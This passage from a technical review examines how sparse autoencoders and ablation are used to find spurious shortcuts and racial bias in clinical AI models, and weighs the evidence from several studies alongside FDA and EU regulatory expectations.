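Ahsan and Wallace next tested whether ablating the latent reduces bias. For each condition, they had the models write 500 short descriptions of invented patients, including each patient's race. The table compares the share of Black patients after ablation with the share after adding an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

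| Condition | Model | Unmodified | With instruction | With latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation reduced the share by an average of 34 percentage points, and the instruction reduced it by 18. The test favoured ablation because Ahsan and Wallace picked conditions that strongly activate the latent. They also rebuilt the activations from the SAE after removing the latent, so reconstruction errors may have caused some of the change. They call the task somewhat contrived.

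A more realistic test used real summaries of hospital stays, with two copies of each, one describing the patient as African-American and the other as white. The models judged from each copy whether the patient was at risk of a condition. A fourth set, Q-Pain, contains 100 pairs of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. The gap in the table is the log odds of "Yes" for the Black version minus that for the white version.

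| Task | Model | Gap before any correction | Effect of ablating race latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 437 summaries | 2 billion | 0.15 | None |
| Gestational hypertension, 229 summaries | 2 billion | 0.18 | Reduced by 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids, 223 summaries | 9 billion | 0.51 | Reduced by 0.05 |
| Pain medication, 100 pairs | 2 billion | 0.17 | None |
| Pain medication, 100 pairs | 9 billion | −0.20 | None |

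All five gaps were statistically significant. A gap of 0.51 means changing the stated race raised the odds of a "Yes" by about two thirds. On the pain cases, the larger model was less likely to recommend medication for Black patients, but the smaller one was more likely to.

This time they ablated every latent whose new description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Removing them in five consecutive layers worked no better than removing them in one. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race shrank the gap in four of the five tasks. In the cocaine task, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients.

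Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models represent race in one place for simple tasks but mix it with clinical concepts when they process a real note. If so, removing race would also remove medical information. Alternatively, the SAE's latents may miss part of what the models encode about race, for example in the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. An earlier study by Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), also examined how such models encode racial bias.

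In these realistic tasks, swapping a word in the note revealed the bias, and adding a sentence to the prompt usually reduced it more than the SAE did. The SAE contributed a list of associations to test. Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs* quotes Ahsan describing a more ambitious use, in which a doctor would see a race latent "light up" and know that race is informing the output. But an active latent shows only that the model encodes race. In the realistic tasks, ablating any one of the race latents changed the log odds by at most about 0.07.

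Wallace also describes the work as the first use of SAEs on physicians' notes, but *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) had already used them to study medical coding, which means assigning standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's record. That study retrained its SAEs because the first ones had learned from padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, and contained many medically irrelevant features. Ablating features of the first SAEs had still strongly affected the coding model, so a large ablation effect does not show that an SAE has found sensible features.

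### Misleading hints

A spurious cue can also come from the user. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. They asked each question once without a hint and once with a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. On 135 questions, the model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the suggested answer with it.

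Removing the SAE latents most activated by the hint corrected none of these 135 answers. The pair then averaged the difference between the activations with and without the hint, and subtracted this average from the activations at layer 29. They report that this corrected 21.9% of the answers, while the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers on questions without hints. Using separate averages for two clusters of questions corrected 29.2% of the answers, but the model kept only 73.0% of its correct answers on questions without hints.

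These results are too weak to support much. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz calculated the averages from the same 135 questions and describe no separate test set. Neither 21.9% nor 29.2% corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 135. They conclude that the model spreads the hint over many shifting features, but the latents may instead fit MedGemma poorly, because their SAEs were built for Gemma 3, the general model from which MedGemma derives. They acknowledge that they did not compare steering against instructing the model to ignore the hint.

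### Subtracting the template

A hospital's documentation habits are harder to list in advance than race or a planted hint. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) introduces CAST, a method that searches for latents tied to formatting and removes them while a classifier trains. The classifier predicts from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The study used 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. About 1,830 of them (3.7%) belonged to patients who died in that period.

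Mu and Chen trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the activations of two language models pretrained on clinical notes, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. A language model described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, assigned it to a category such as "clinical" or "formatting artefact", and classified it as related or unrelated to mortality. They ran this step three times and marked a latent for removal only if all three runs labelled it an artefact unrelated to mortality. About half of the latents that at least one run had labelled an artefact met this standard.

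Some of the marked latents responded to line breaks, semicolons, ticked boxes, or the point where a note moves from "response" to "plan". Others responded to the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC to protect patients. A classifier that relied on these placeholders could behave differently in a working hospital, where notes contain real names and dates.

For each word, CAST subtracts the contribution of the marked latents from the activation *h*:

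*h*′ = *h* − Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the strengths *z*ⱼ and directions *d*ⱼ of the marked latents only. Everything else in the activation stays, including the part that the SAE cannot reconstruct. The layers up to this point are frozen, and the later layers train on *h*′, so they have to learn to predict death without the marked latents.

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the identified artefacts from the text before training. The table gives AUROCs on MIMIC-IV for two types of SAE.

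| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting the artefacts from the text achieved almost 90% of the gain from the TopK version of CAST, without access to the model's internals at prediction time. In the other three cases, deletion lowered the AUROC, so CAST was the safer correction, although it also lowered the AUROC in three of its eight configurations.

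When Mu and Chen resampled the test patients, the improvement in AUROC was statistically significant in four of the eight. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when few patients die, did not improve significantly in any. They trained each model with only one random seed, so chance variation in training may also have contributed to the differences.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from removing shortcuts. Test notes from the same hospital contain the same spurious correlations, so removing a shortcut should usually leave the score unchanged or lower it. A higher score at the same hospital suggests that the marked latents were mostly noise that the classifier had overfitted to. Removing a real template shortcut should help at a hospital with different templates, but Mu and Chen had no such data. They also tested the classifiers on MIMIC-III,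 where the results were again mixed, but those notes come from the same hospital.

Mu and Chen ran one control that supports their choice of latents. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, they removed equal numbers of artefact latents and mortality-related latents in separate runs. Performance improved when they removed the artefact latents and worsened when they removed the mortality-related ones, so the gain did not come merely from deleting part of the activation. Removing equally active latents that belonged to neither group would have been a stricter comparison.

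### What the filter left in

CAST marks latents by what they seem to represent, whether or not the classifier uses them. To find which latents the classifier uses, Mu and Chen summed the gradient estimate *A*, described earlier, over all the words in a note. On 30 notes, they compared the estimates with the exact effect of removing each of about 180 latents. The average rank correlation was 0.976, so the estimate is good at finding the most influential latents. It is less accurate at measuring how much influence each one has, with an average relative error of 0.38.

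At layer 11 of ClinicalBERT, the latents that raised the predicted risk of death included ones for palliative care, metastatic cancer and acute kidney failure. Latents for walking independently lowered it most. Mu and Chen present these as signs that the classifier relies on clinically meaningful evidence, and much of the list is plausible.

Their longer list in the appendix is less reassuring. The latent that pushes predictions most strongly towards death (+0.21) responds to a "soft" abdomen, a normal finding in a physical examination. The main table omits this latent. It may be responding to a standard examination template that doctors use more often for some patients than for others.

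The main table also lists a latent named "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, with an effect of +0.15. Its example passage in the appendix reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" and then mentions drainage, which looks like standard advice about when to call a doctor after leaving hospital. The language model had described the latent as worsening or new symptoms, and the search for a matching diagnostic code apparently returned a lung disease. For another latent, which lowers the predicted risk, the example is the section heading "major surgical or invasive procedure".

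All three latents are candidate shortcuts that passed the filter because the language model gave them clinical descriptions. Running the same language model three times can catch inconsistent labels but not a mistake it makes every time. Mu and Chen suggest using the estimates to find influential latents that their labelling missed, and this seems to work here. The next step would be to delete the discharge advice or the abdominal findings from a few hundred notes and measure how the predicted risk changes.

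### Records as sequences of events

Hospitals also store much of a patient's history as coded events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a laboratory result. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that predicts the next event in such a sequence. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents at ten points in the network. In the first layer, each latent responded to three kinds of event on average. By layer 6, the average was 30, and some latents matched recognisable clinical situations. One responded to the combination of sedatives and opioids given to patients on ventilators.

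The most serious problem they report is a trace left by treatment, like the chest drain. When doctors expect a patient to die, they may withdraw treatment and order comfort care. A model that reads the whole record can then predict the death from these orders. To avoid this, the team cut the records off after 48 hours and trained new classifiers to predict death in hospital, using MIMIC-IV and eICU, which covers 208 hospitals. The table gives AUROCs for classifiers based on the SAE's latents, on the original activations, and on simple counts of events.

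| Data | SAE latents | Original activations | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |

The SAE's latents appear to be the best predictors when they cover the whole stay, but most of that advantage depends on events near the end. On the first 48 hours of stays in MIMIC-IV, they did worse than event counts. Some of the near-perfect scores may come from the outcome itself, because Sainsbury and colleagues excluded the record of death from the event counts but do not describe excluding it from the sequences used for the other two columns.

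Shortening the records exposed this leak, and the SAE played no part in finding it. The latent most strongly linked to death in MIMIC-IV responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white-cell count. This combination is a plausible sign of severe illness, so an auditor who looked only at this latent would have had no reason to suspect comfort-care orders.

The latents were also unstable. Across three training runs, only 21% of those at layer 6 had a close match in every run. The team tested whether ablating latents for slow blood clotting would weaken the link the model had learned between warfarin, a blood thinner, and slower clotting. In all four versions of the experiment, the effect fell within the range produced by ablating random sets of latents. This was true even though the team used a more precise form of ablation that, like CAST, removes only the chosen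 latents' contribution, which reduced the background noise about 86-fold.

A second study of coded records, *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), reports more encouraging results for readability. In a model trained on MIMIC-IV, some individual latents appeared to match known clinical syndromes, and their activity agreed with diagnostic codes held back for testing. Activation patching suggested that the model builds these latents from simpler ones in earlier layers. These findings concern what the model has learned about disease and do not identify a shortcut.

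### Vital signs and laboratory values over time

Intensive-care data add a further difficulty because a meaningful pattern may involve several measurements over many hours. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed an SAE for such patterns and applied it to five models that use the first 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict death in hospital, readmission or a long stay.

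Each of the SAE's 1,280 latents has a short list of variables, such as blood pressure and the dose of a drug that raises it, and up to four time windows. At each time step, the SAE adds up the latent's signal from those listed variables that have a recorded value. It then weights the sum by

*g*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where *t* is the time, μ is the centre of the window and σ is its width. If the window is centred on hour 30 and has a width of 4 hours, the weight is 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.01 at hour 42. An auditor can therefore see which measurements a latent combines and when it is active.

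Some of the latents linked to a high risk of death matched respiratory failure, or shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated 30 of the descriptions, with average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. Yeo and colleagues found that removing latents in order of estimated importance worsened predictions more than removing them in random order. The models' predictions therefore depend on at least some of these latents. The other two studies of patient records do not establish such a dependence.

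They also tested whether the latents of a model trained on MIMIC-III remained useful on MIMIC-IV, using only admissions from 2014 onwards because the two databases otherwise share patients. Mu and Chen describe no such precaution for their test on MIMIC-III, so some of their test patients may also have been in the training data.

Yeo and colleagues do not report looking for shortcuts, and their design may make some harder to find. Training rewards latents whose variables belong to a single organ system, which makes them easier to interpret. Removing this reward and the time windows lowered a measure of how fully each latent is confined to one system from 91.9% to 36.9%. But a spurious cue may span several organ systems. For example, staff may order more tests of every kind for a patient they are worried about, and a model could use the number of tests instead of the results.

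Their measure of clinical plausibility has a similar bias. It checks whether an explanation gives the most weight to measurements that indicate severe organ failure. This is reasonable if the model relies on those measurements, but if it relied on how often staff ordered tests, an explanation that wrongly pointed to failing kidneys would score better than an accurate one.

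## Who decides whether a feature is medically valid?

Ablation can show that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, but not whether it should. To call that link spurious, someone has to explain why drains occur with the disease and determine whether the same process operates where the hospital will use the model.

### Three causal paths

A drain is a consequence of the diagnosis, so a patient whose pneumothorax nobody has recognised cannot have a drain for it.

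Staff take portable X-rays at the bedside with a mobile machine, either because the patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department or because of hospital routine. One ward may X-ray everyone in bed, while another sends everyone who can sit in a wheelchair downstairs. A portable X-ray can therefore be a sign of severe illness, which is real medical information, but it doesn't point to a particular disease, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows how ill the patient is.

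A hospital stamps every X-ray whether or not the patient is ill, so the disease does not cause the stamp. The stamp can still correlate with the disease because each hospital has a different mix of patients. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the National Institutes of Health. But the stamp can't help a doctor at either hospital tell which patients have pneumonia, because every X-ray there has the same one.

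### Would the link survive?

These cases suggest judging a cue by whether its link to the disease would hold at the hospital, and at the point in care, where doctors will use the model. The strength of that link can be measured there with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of sick patients who have the cue divided by the share of healthy patients who have it. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds once the cue is known, so a ratio of 1 means the cue is no evidence either way.

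In the hypothetical archive of 1,000 X-rays, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 2% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a drain was 0.80/0.02 = 40. The absence of a drain was also informative, with a ratio of 0.20/0.98 = 0.20. In the emergency department, nobody has a drain yet, so its absence has a ratio of 1. A model that had learned the archive's ratio would cut every patient's odds of a pneumothorax to about a fifth, so it would estimate a 10% risk as about 2%.

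The table shows the same calculation for other cues. The figures for portable X-rays are invented, and those for the stamp assume that the archive contains equal numbers of X-rays from the two hospitals.

| Cue | Likelihood ratio in the archive | Likelihood ratio where doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible edge of a collapsed lung | 40 | 40, if the collapses look alike |
| No drain | 0.20 | 1 in an emergency department before treatment |
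| Portable X-ray | 2 | 1 on a ward that X-rays everyone in bed |
| Mount Sinai stamp | 2.4 | 1 at Mount Sinai |

The likelihood ratio also measures a cue's value separately from how common the disease is. The visible edge of a collapsed lung is still good evidence of pneumothorax in a hospital with few cases, though a model may need recalibrating there.

Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, proposes a stricter standard, which he calls physiological invariance. It requires

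*P*(*Y* | *Z*, *E*) = *P*(*Y* | *Z*),

where *Y* is the outcome, *Z* is the model's internal representation of the patient's physiology, and *E* is the environment, such as the hospital or the year. Once *Z* is known, the environment should add nothing. His example of a failure is an early-warning system that relies on how often staff order laboratory tests, and then performs badly at a hospital with different ordering habits.

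The paper is conceptual and includes no original experiments. A hospital also does not need the link to hold in every environment, only where its doctors will use the model. Vallée warns that differences in care can change the course of a disease, so removing every trace of the hospital may remove medical information.

### The asthma rule

A well-known case from the 1990s shows that "where the model will be used" has to include the decision it will inform. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

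Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients with pneumonia, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, 20% would die if they stayed home, and 11% of other patients die. A prediction of 5% is correct for asthma patients who will receive the usual intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit an asthma patient needs the 20% figure, but the archive contains almost no asthma patients who stayed home, so there is little data to estimate it. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore calls such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

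According to slides by Caruana (2017), people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, which complicates the repair. If they arrive with milder pneumonia, that part of their lower risk already exists when the doctor decides on admission and would not depend on the decision. The asthma term therefore combines the effects of a valid path and an invalid one, and the model learns only their sum.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, in which each input adds a separate amount to the predicted risk, and each contribution can be plotted. The model learned the same rule, that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it resembles ablating a latent, and would remove the false reassurance. But doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so a weight of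 zero would still be too low, and choosing a better one requires medical knowledge.

Although this model was completely transparent, people still had to judge each of its terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The team suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before removing either term. The predicted risk was also lower when nobody had measured blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors skip the test in patients who look healthy. That link would disappear at a hospital that tests everyone.

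The original project rejected its neural networks, even though they had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried about similar rules they could not see. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, because pregnant women also receive intensive treatment. Today, a list of the network's internal features might reveal such rules.

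### "Discharge" in a discharge note

The criterion is harder to apply when the auditor cannot tell what a latent represents. In the study of 30-day mortality, Mu and Chen list a latent named "discharge mentions" that lowers the log odds of death by 0.18 on average. They group it with signs of recovery or lower risk.

The dataset leaves out patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice, so everyone in it was discharged alive, and discharge alone cannot distinguish them. The latent may respond to phrases about going home rather than to a nursing facility, which would be a sign of recovery and would probably hold at other hospitals. It may equally respond to a template with a long section of discharge instructions, which another hospital may not use. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by changing the template in a few hundred notes while keeping the destination, then doing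 the reverse.

Whether a feature is valid also depends on when the model is used. A model that reads the finished note can use either kind of wording, but one that doctors consult on the second day of the stay cannot.

Another of the study's latents represents palliative care and raises the log odds of death by 0.18. Doctors arrange palliative care for people with serious illnesses, so this link probably holds almost everywhere and passes the criterion. Yet a doctor using the model to decide whom to offer palliative care would learn little from this latent, because it reflects a judgement a colleague has already made. The criterion tests only whether a cue is reliable. To measure whether the model gives the doctor new information, the auditor would have to score it only on patients for whom nobody has yet mentioned palliative care.

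### Race as evidence

A patient's race can be linked to a label because the disease is more common in one group, because hospitals treat the groups differently, or for no medical reason.

Uterine fibroids are more common in Black women, so one could argue that race should raise the estimated risk. Ahsan and Wallace argue against this for the task they studied, in which a model is used to find evidence of a condition in one patient's history. The word "African-American" is not a finding in that history, and they want the model to base its output on the individual record rather than on population averages. Another objection is practical: the models' explanations in their steering experiment never mentioned race, so a doctor who had already considered prevalence could unknowingly count it twice.

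This argument is weaker for a screening programme that has little information about each person. If prevalence matters there, the developer can give the model an explicit estimate from local patients instead of leaving it to infer prevalence from a word in the note.

Ahsan and Wallace cite studies in which Black patients were less likely to be offered pain medication than white patients with comparable pain. A model trained to predict what doctors prescribe would learn this disparity. If the disparity is widespread, the correlation would hold at a new hospital, so the criterion would pass a feature that no one should want. The problem is that the label records the treatment patients received, not the treatment they needed. Vallée describes a similar problem with risk scores that use the cost of care to estimate illness: at the same score, marginalised patients may be sicker. An auditor therefore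 has to ask whether the label measures the right thing before asking whether a cue predicts it reliably.

Requiring demographic parity as a remedy, so that a model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group, forces errors when disease rates differ between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in one group have a disease and 50 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model flags 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. To flag 7.5% of both, it would have to miss 25 sick patients in the first group and raise 25 false alarms in the second. Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity for the related reason that the model may ignore relevant clinical features that happen to be associated with race.

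One test changes only the stated race in a note and checks whether the model's answer changes. A model can pass and still flag more patients in one group if their notes contain more evidence of the disease. But the test does not catch a model that infers race from other details. Ahsan and Wallace worry that internal analysis may not solve this either, because if a model mixes race with clinical concepts, an auditor who sees a clinical latent activate still has to work out whether it is a proxy for race.

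The case for keeping other demographic features is stronger. Vallée points out that men and women process some drugs differently, and that a representation that omitted this difference would reflect physiology less accurately, even if it looked statistically stable.

### Doctors, language models and written specifications

Doctors can explain why a feature predicts an outcome. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how researchers took the asthma rule to the doctors on the project. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and attributed it to the treatment that patients with asthma received. This explanation showed that the rule was dangerous, and a simple vote on whether asthma was a "valid" feature would have missed it.

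But someone first had to find the rule surprising, and it was surprising because it contradicted medical expectations. A shortcut that fits those expectations, such as a chest drain raising the predicted probability of a pneumothorax, may go unquestioned. Plausibility ratings have the same weakness. Clinicians in the study by Yeo and colleagues gave the descriptions of latents high scores, which shows that the descriptions made medical sense to them, but a clear description of a drain latent might score just as well. It would be more useful to ask clinicians whether the cue can exist before the diagnosis and whether it depends on a hospital's routine.

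Language models are cheaper judges than doctors. Mu and Chen used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and measured the agreement between its three runs with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of pairs of labels that agree and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the question of whether a latent is an artefact, kappa ranged from 0.749 to 0.806 across 12 combinations of language model, layer and type of SAE.

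In the combination with the highest kappa, all three runs agreed on 93.3% of the latents. On the rest, they split two to one, so one pair in three still agreed, and *P* is 0.933 + 0.067/3 = 0.955. The reported kappa implies that *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.77. It is this high because most latents are clearly not artefacts, and the runs usually agreed on those. They agreed less on the suspicious latents, only about half of which met the condition for removal in all three runs.

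Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the labels are correct, because all three runs used the same language model, instructions and example passages. Checking them requires separate evidence, such as clinicians' labels or the latent's effect at another hospital. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians' labels would be a stronger test, and that the features they removed may carry some valid information.

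The instructions may have caused some of the mistakes. The language model had to judge whether each latent was related to mortality, not whether the link would hold elsewhere. It answered yes for 71% to 80% of the latents, depending on the combination, which is too many for the label to be much help. A single yes was also enough to keep a latent in the model, which protected shortcuts. For latents that responded to formatting, the language model was told to base its search terms for diagnostic codes on whatever medical context was visible. This probably explains why a latent for the surgery section heading was given a code for surgical complications.

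A written specification can help both kinds of judge answer the right question. For the pneumothorax model, the specification might state that doctors will use the model on emergency patients before any treatment, and that the model must not rely on anything that appears only after the diagnosis or that identifies the hospital. Unlike a list of forbidden objects, these rules cover cues that nobody has thought of yet. They also make disagreements easier to settle, because two doctors who disagree about a latent can check whether the cue was present before treatment.

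The specification has to come from people who know how the hospital works, and it can be wrong. A language model could then use it to sort the latents, and doctors would review those with the largest gradient estimates. Mu and Chen suggest that reviewing a few hundred of the thousands of latents would be enough, and these would include the latent for a "soft" abdomen.

### What regulators ask for

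In its draft recommendations to manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that a model can learn spurious correlations from features specific to a scanner or clinical site, or from the rulers that appear in photographs of melanomas. It adds that validation data with the same confounders can hide these correlations.

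The FDA's main remedies concern data and performance. It recommends testing on data from different sites than those used for development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for results by subgroup. These checks should expose many shortcuts based on stamps and scanners. Shortcuts based on drains are harder to catch because doctors use drains at every site, and the FDA's examples of relevant patient characteristics include disease severity but not treatment already received.

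The FDA asks manufacturers for a model's architecture, its inputs and outputs, and "a description of features", in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. A manufacturer could provide all this without testing which features the trained model uses. The FDA's recommendations on data, risk assessment and model development do not include such a test either.

The FDA is more demanding about doctors' judgements when those judgements define the correct diagnosis. It asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, whether they worked without seeing each other's answers and how much they disagreed. Researchers who ask clinicians to rate a model's features could report the same details.

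None of this is binding. In July 2026, the FDA's website still labeled the document a draft and "not for implementation", and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to evidence about a model's internals. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, report that its rules for high-risk systems require providers to give users enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the system's limitations and oversee it effectively, but do not prescribe heat maps or any other method of explanation. A manufacturer could use an audit of the model's internals to help meet these duties, but on this reading the Act does not require one.

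## How can an internal audit go wrong?

An auditor can give false reassurance by clearing a model that relies on a shortcut, and a hospital may then deploy a model that misses untreated patients. If the auditor instead raises a false alarm by reporting a shortcut that the model does not use, a developer may discard a sound model or remove medical information from it.

A single ablation can miss a cue that the model encodes in several places, as may have happened with head L8H10. Wrong drain labels or small test groups can distort a result in either direction. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add other risks, though most of the evidence about them comes from language models.

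### Cues that the dictionary misses

An auditor who reads through an SAE's latents will find the chest drain only if some latent represents it. This is hard to check on a real model because nobody has a complete list of its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, which an auditor of a real model would have to guess.

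In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which learns its activation thresholds) recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

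The features in this test occurred independently, which Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge is unlike a real network. A drain would also be easier to recover than most of the test's features, since it appears in 9.8% of the hypothetical archive. But a text stamp from one small ward might be rare enough for an SAE to miss.

TopK's advantage depends on a good choice of *k*. In another test with artificial features, TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when *k* rose from 20 to 50, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026).

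An audit's result also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, a language model, only 30% of the 131,000 latents had a close match in the other run. On a much smaller model, they trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Rare latents were the least likely to recur, and ReLU SAEs were more consistent across runs than TopK ones. Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable, including one for country names in US Supreme Court citations. An auditor with a single SAE could therefore miss a cue that would have appeared in another run.

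An SAE can also split a cue over many latents. In the toy pneumothorax model, a drain adds 3.0 to the log odds. Suppose an SAE has ten drain latents, one for each combination of side and position, and exactly one activates for each patient with a drain. If all ten activate equally often, removing any one of them lowers these patients' average log odds by only 0.3, and an auditor might dismiss all ten. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent, because a different latent may carry it.

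If someone already suspects a cue, the auditor can look for it with a linear probe on the original activations, without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For unsuspected cues, the auditor can train several SAEs, examine the latents from all of them, and ablate similar latents together. The auditor can also add a faint mark to a small share of the X-rays before training the SAE. If a probe can detect the mark but no latent corresponds to it, the SAE would probably miss a real cue that is equally rare.

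### Cues in the unexplained part

An activation *h* is the sum of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction *ĥ* and an error *e*. A rare cue can be in *e* without lowering the usual reconstruction score much.

If a stamp appears on 2% of X-rays and moves the activation by half the typical distance between an activation and the average, it accounts for 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5² ≈ 0.5% of the variance. The SAE that Renzulli and colleagues trained on MedCLIP explained 98% of the variance, so it could have left out a cue of this size entirely. The diagnosis could still depend heavily on the stamp, because its effect on the score depends on the later layers' weights, not on its share of the variance.

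Corrections can fail for the same reason. CAST, the method for removing formatting latents from clinical notes, keeps *e* by design, so any part of the shortcut in *e* would remain.

An auditor can check for this by training a probe on *e* instead of *h*, but this again requires a suspected cue. Without one, the auditor can replace *h* with *ĥ*, run the rest of the model and see which patients' scores change most. If most of these patients come from one ward or have the same device, *e* may contain a cue that the model uses.

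### Cues missing from the audit data

If a cue appears in one X-ray in 200, a random sample of 500 has about an 8% chance (0.995⁵⁰⁰) of including no X-rays with the cue. On average, the sample would include 2.5, too few to describe a latent reliably. If a cue is absent from all 500, it could still be present in up to about 0.6% of the archive (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

A larger sample from the same source does not help if the source lacks the cue or contains it in only one form. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in a language model that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a similar case, in which a latent for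 refusing requests was found in chat data but did not generalize to web text. By analogy, a latent that detects one hospital's drains might not respond to a different type of tube at another hospital.

The best protection is to choose audit images deliberately. They should come from the hospital that will use the model, cover every scanner and ward, and include extra images of patients who break the usual pattern, such as those with a pneumothorax but no chest drain. Reporting the number of images in each group also shows which cues the audit was too small to find.

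### Convincing names for uninformative latents

The name given to a latent can cause a false alarm. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test, in which it has to recognise the words that activate a latent. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for larger models. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers fed a model random numbers in place of words.

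The random models had learned nothing, so their well-named latents must reflect patterns already in the text. Similarly, an SAE might find a convincing "chest drain" latent in a network that has never learned to diagnose anything.

Latents from models with random weights tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas those from the later layers of trained models responded to more varied words. An auditor can therefore repeat the analysis on a copy of the clinical model with random weights, as Wesp and colleagues did, and compare how varied the activating inputs are.

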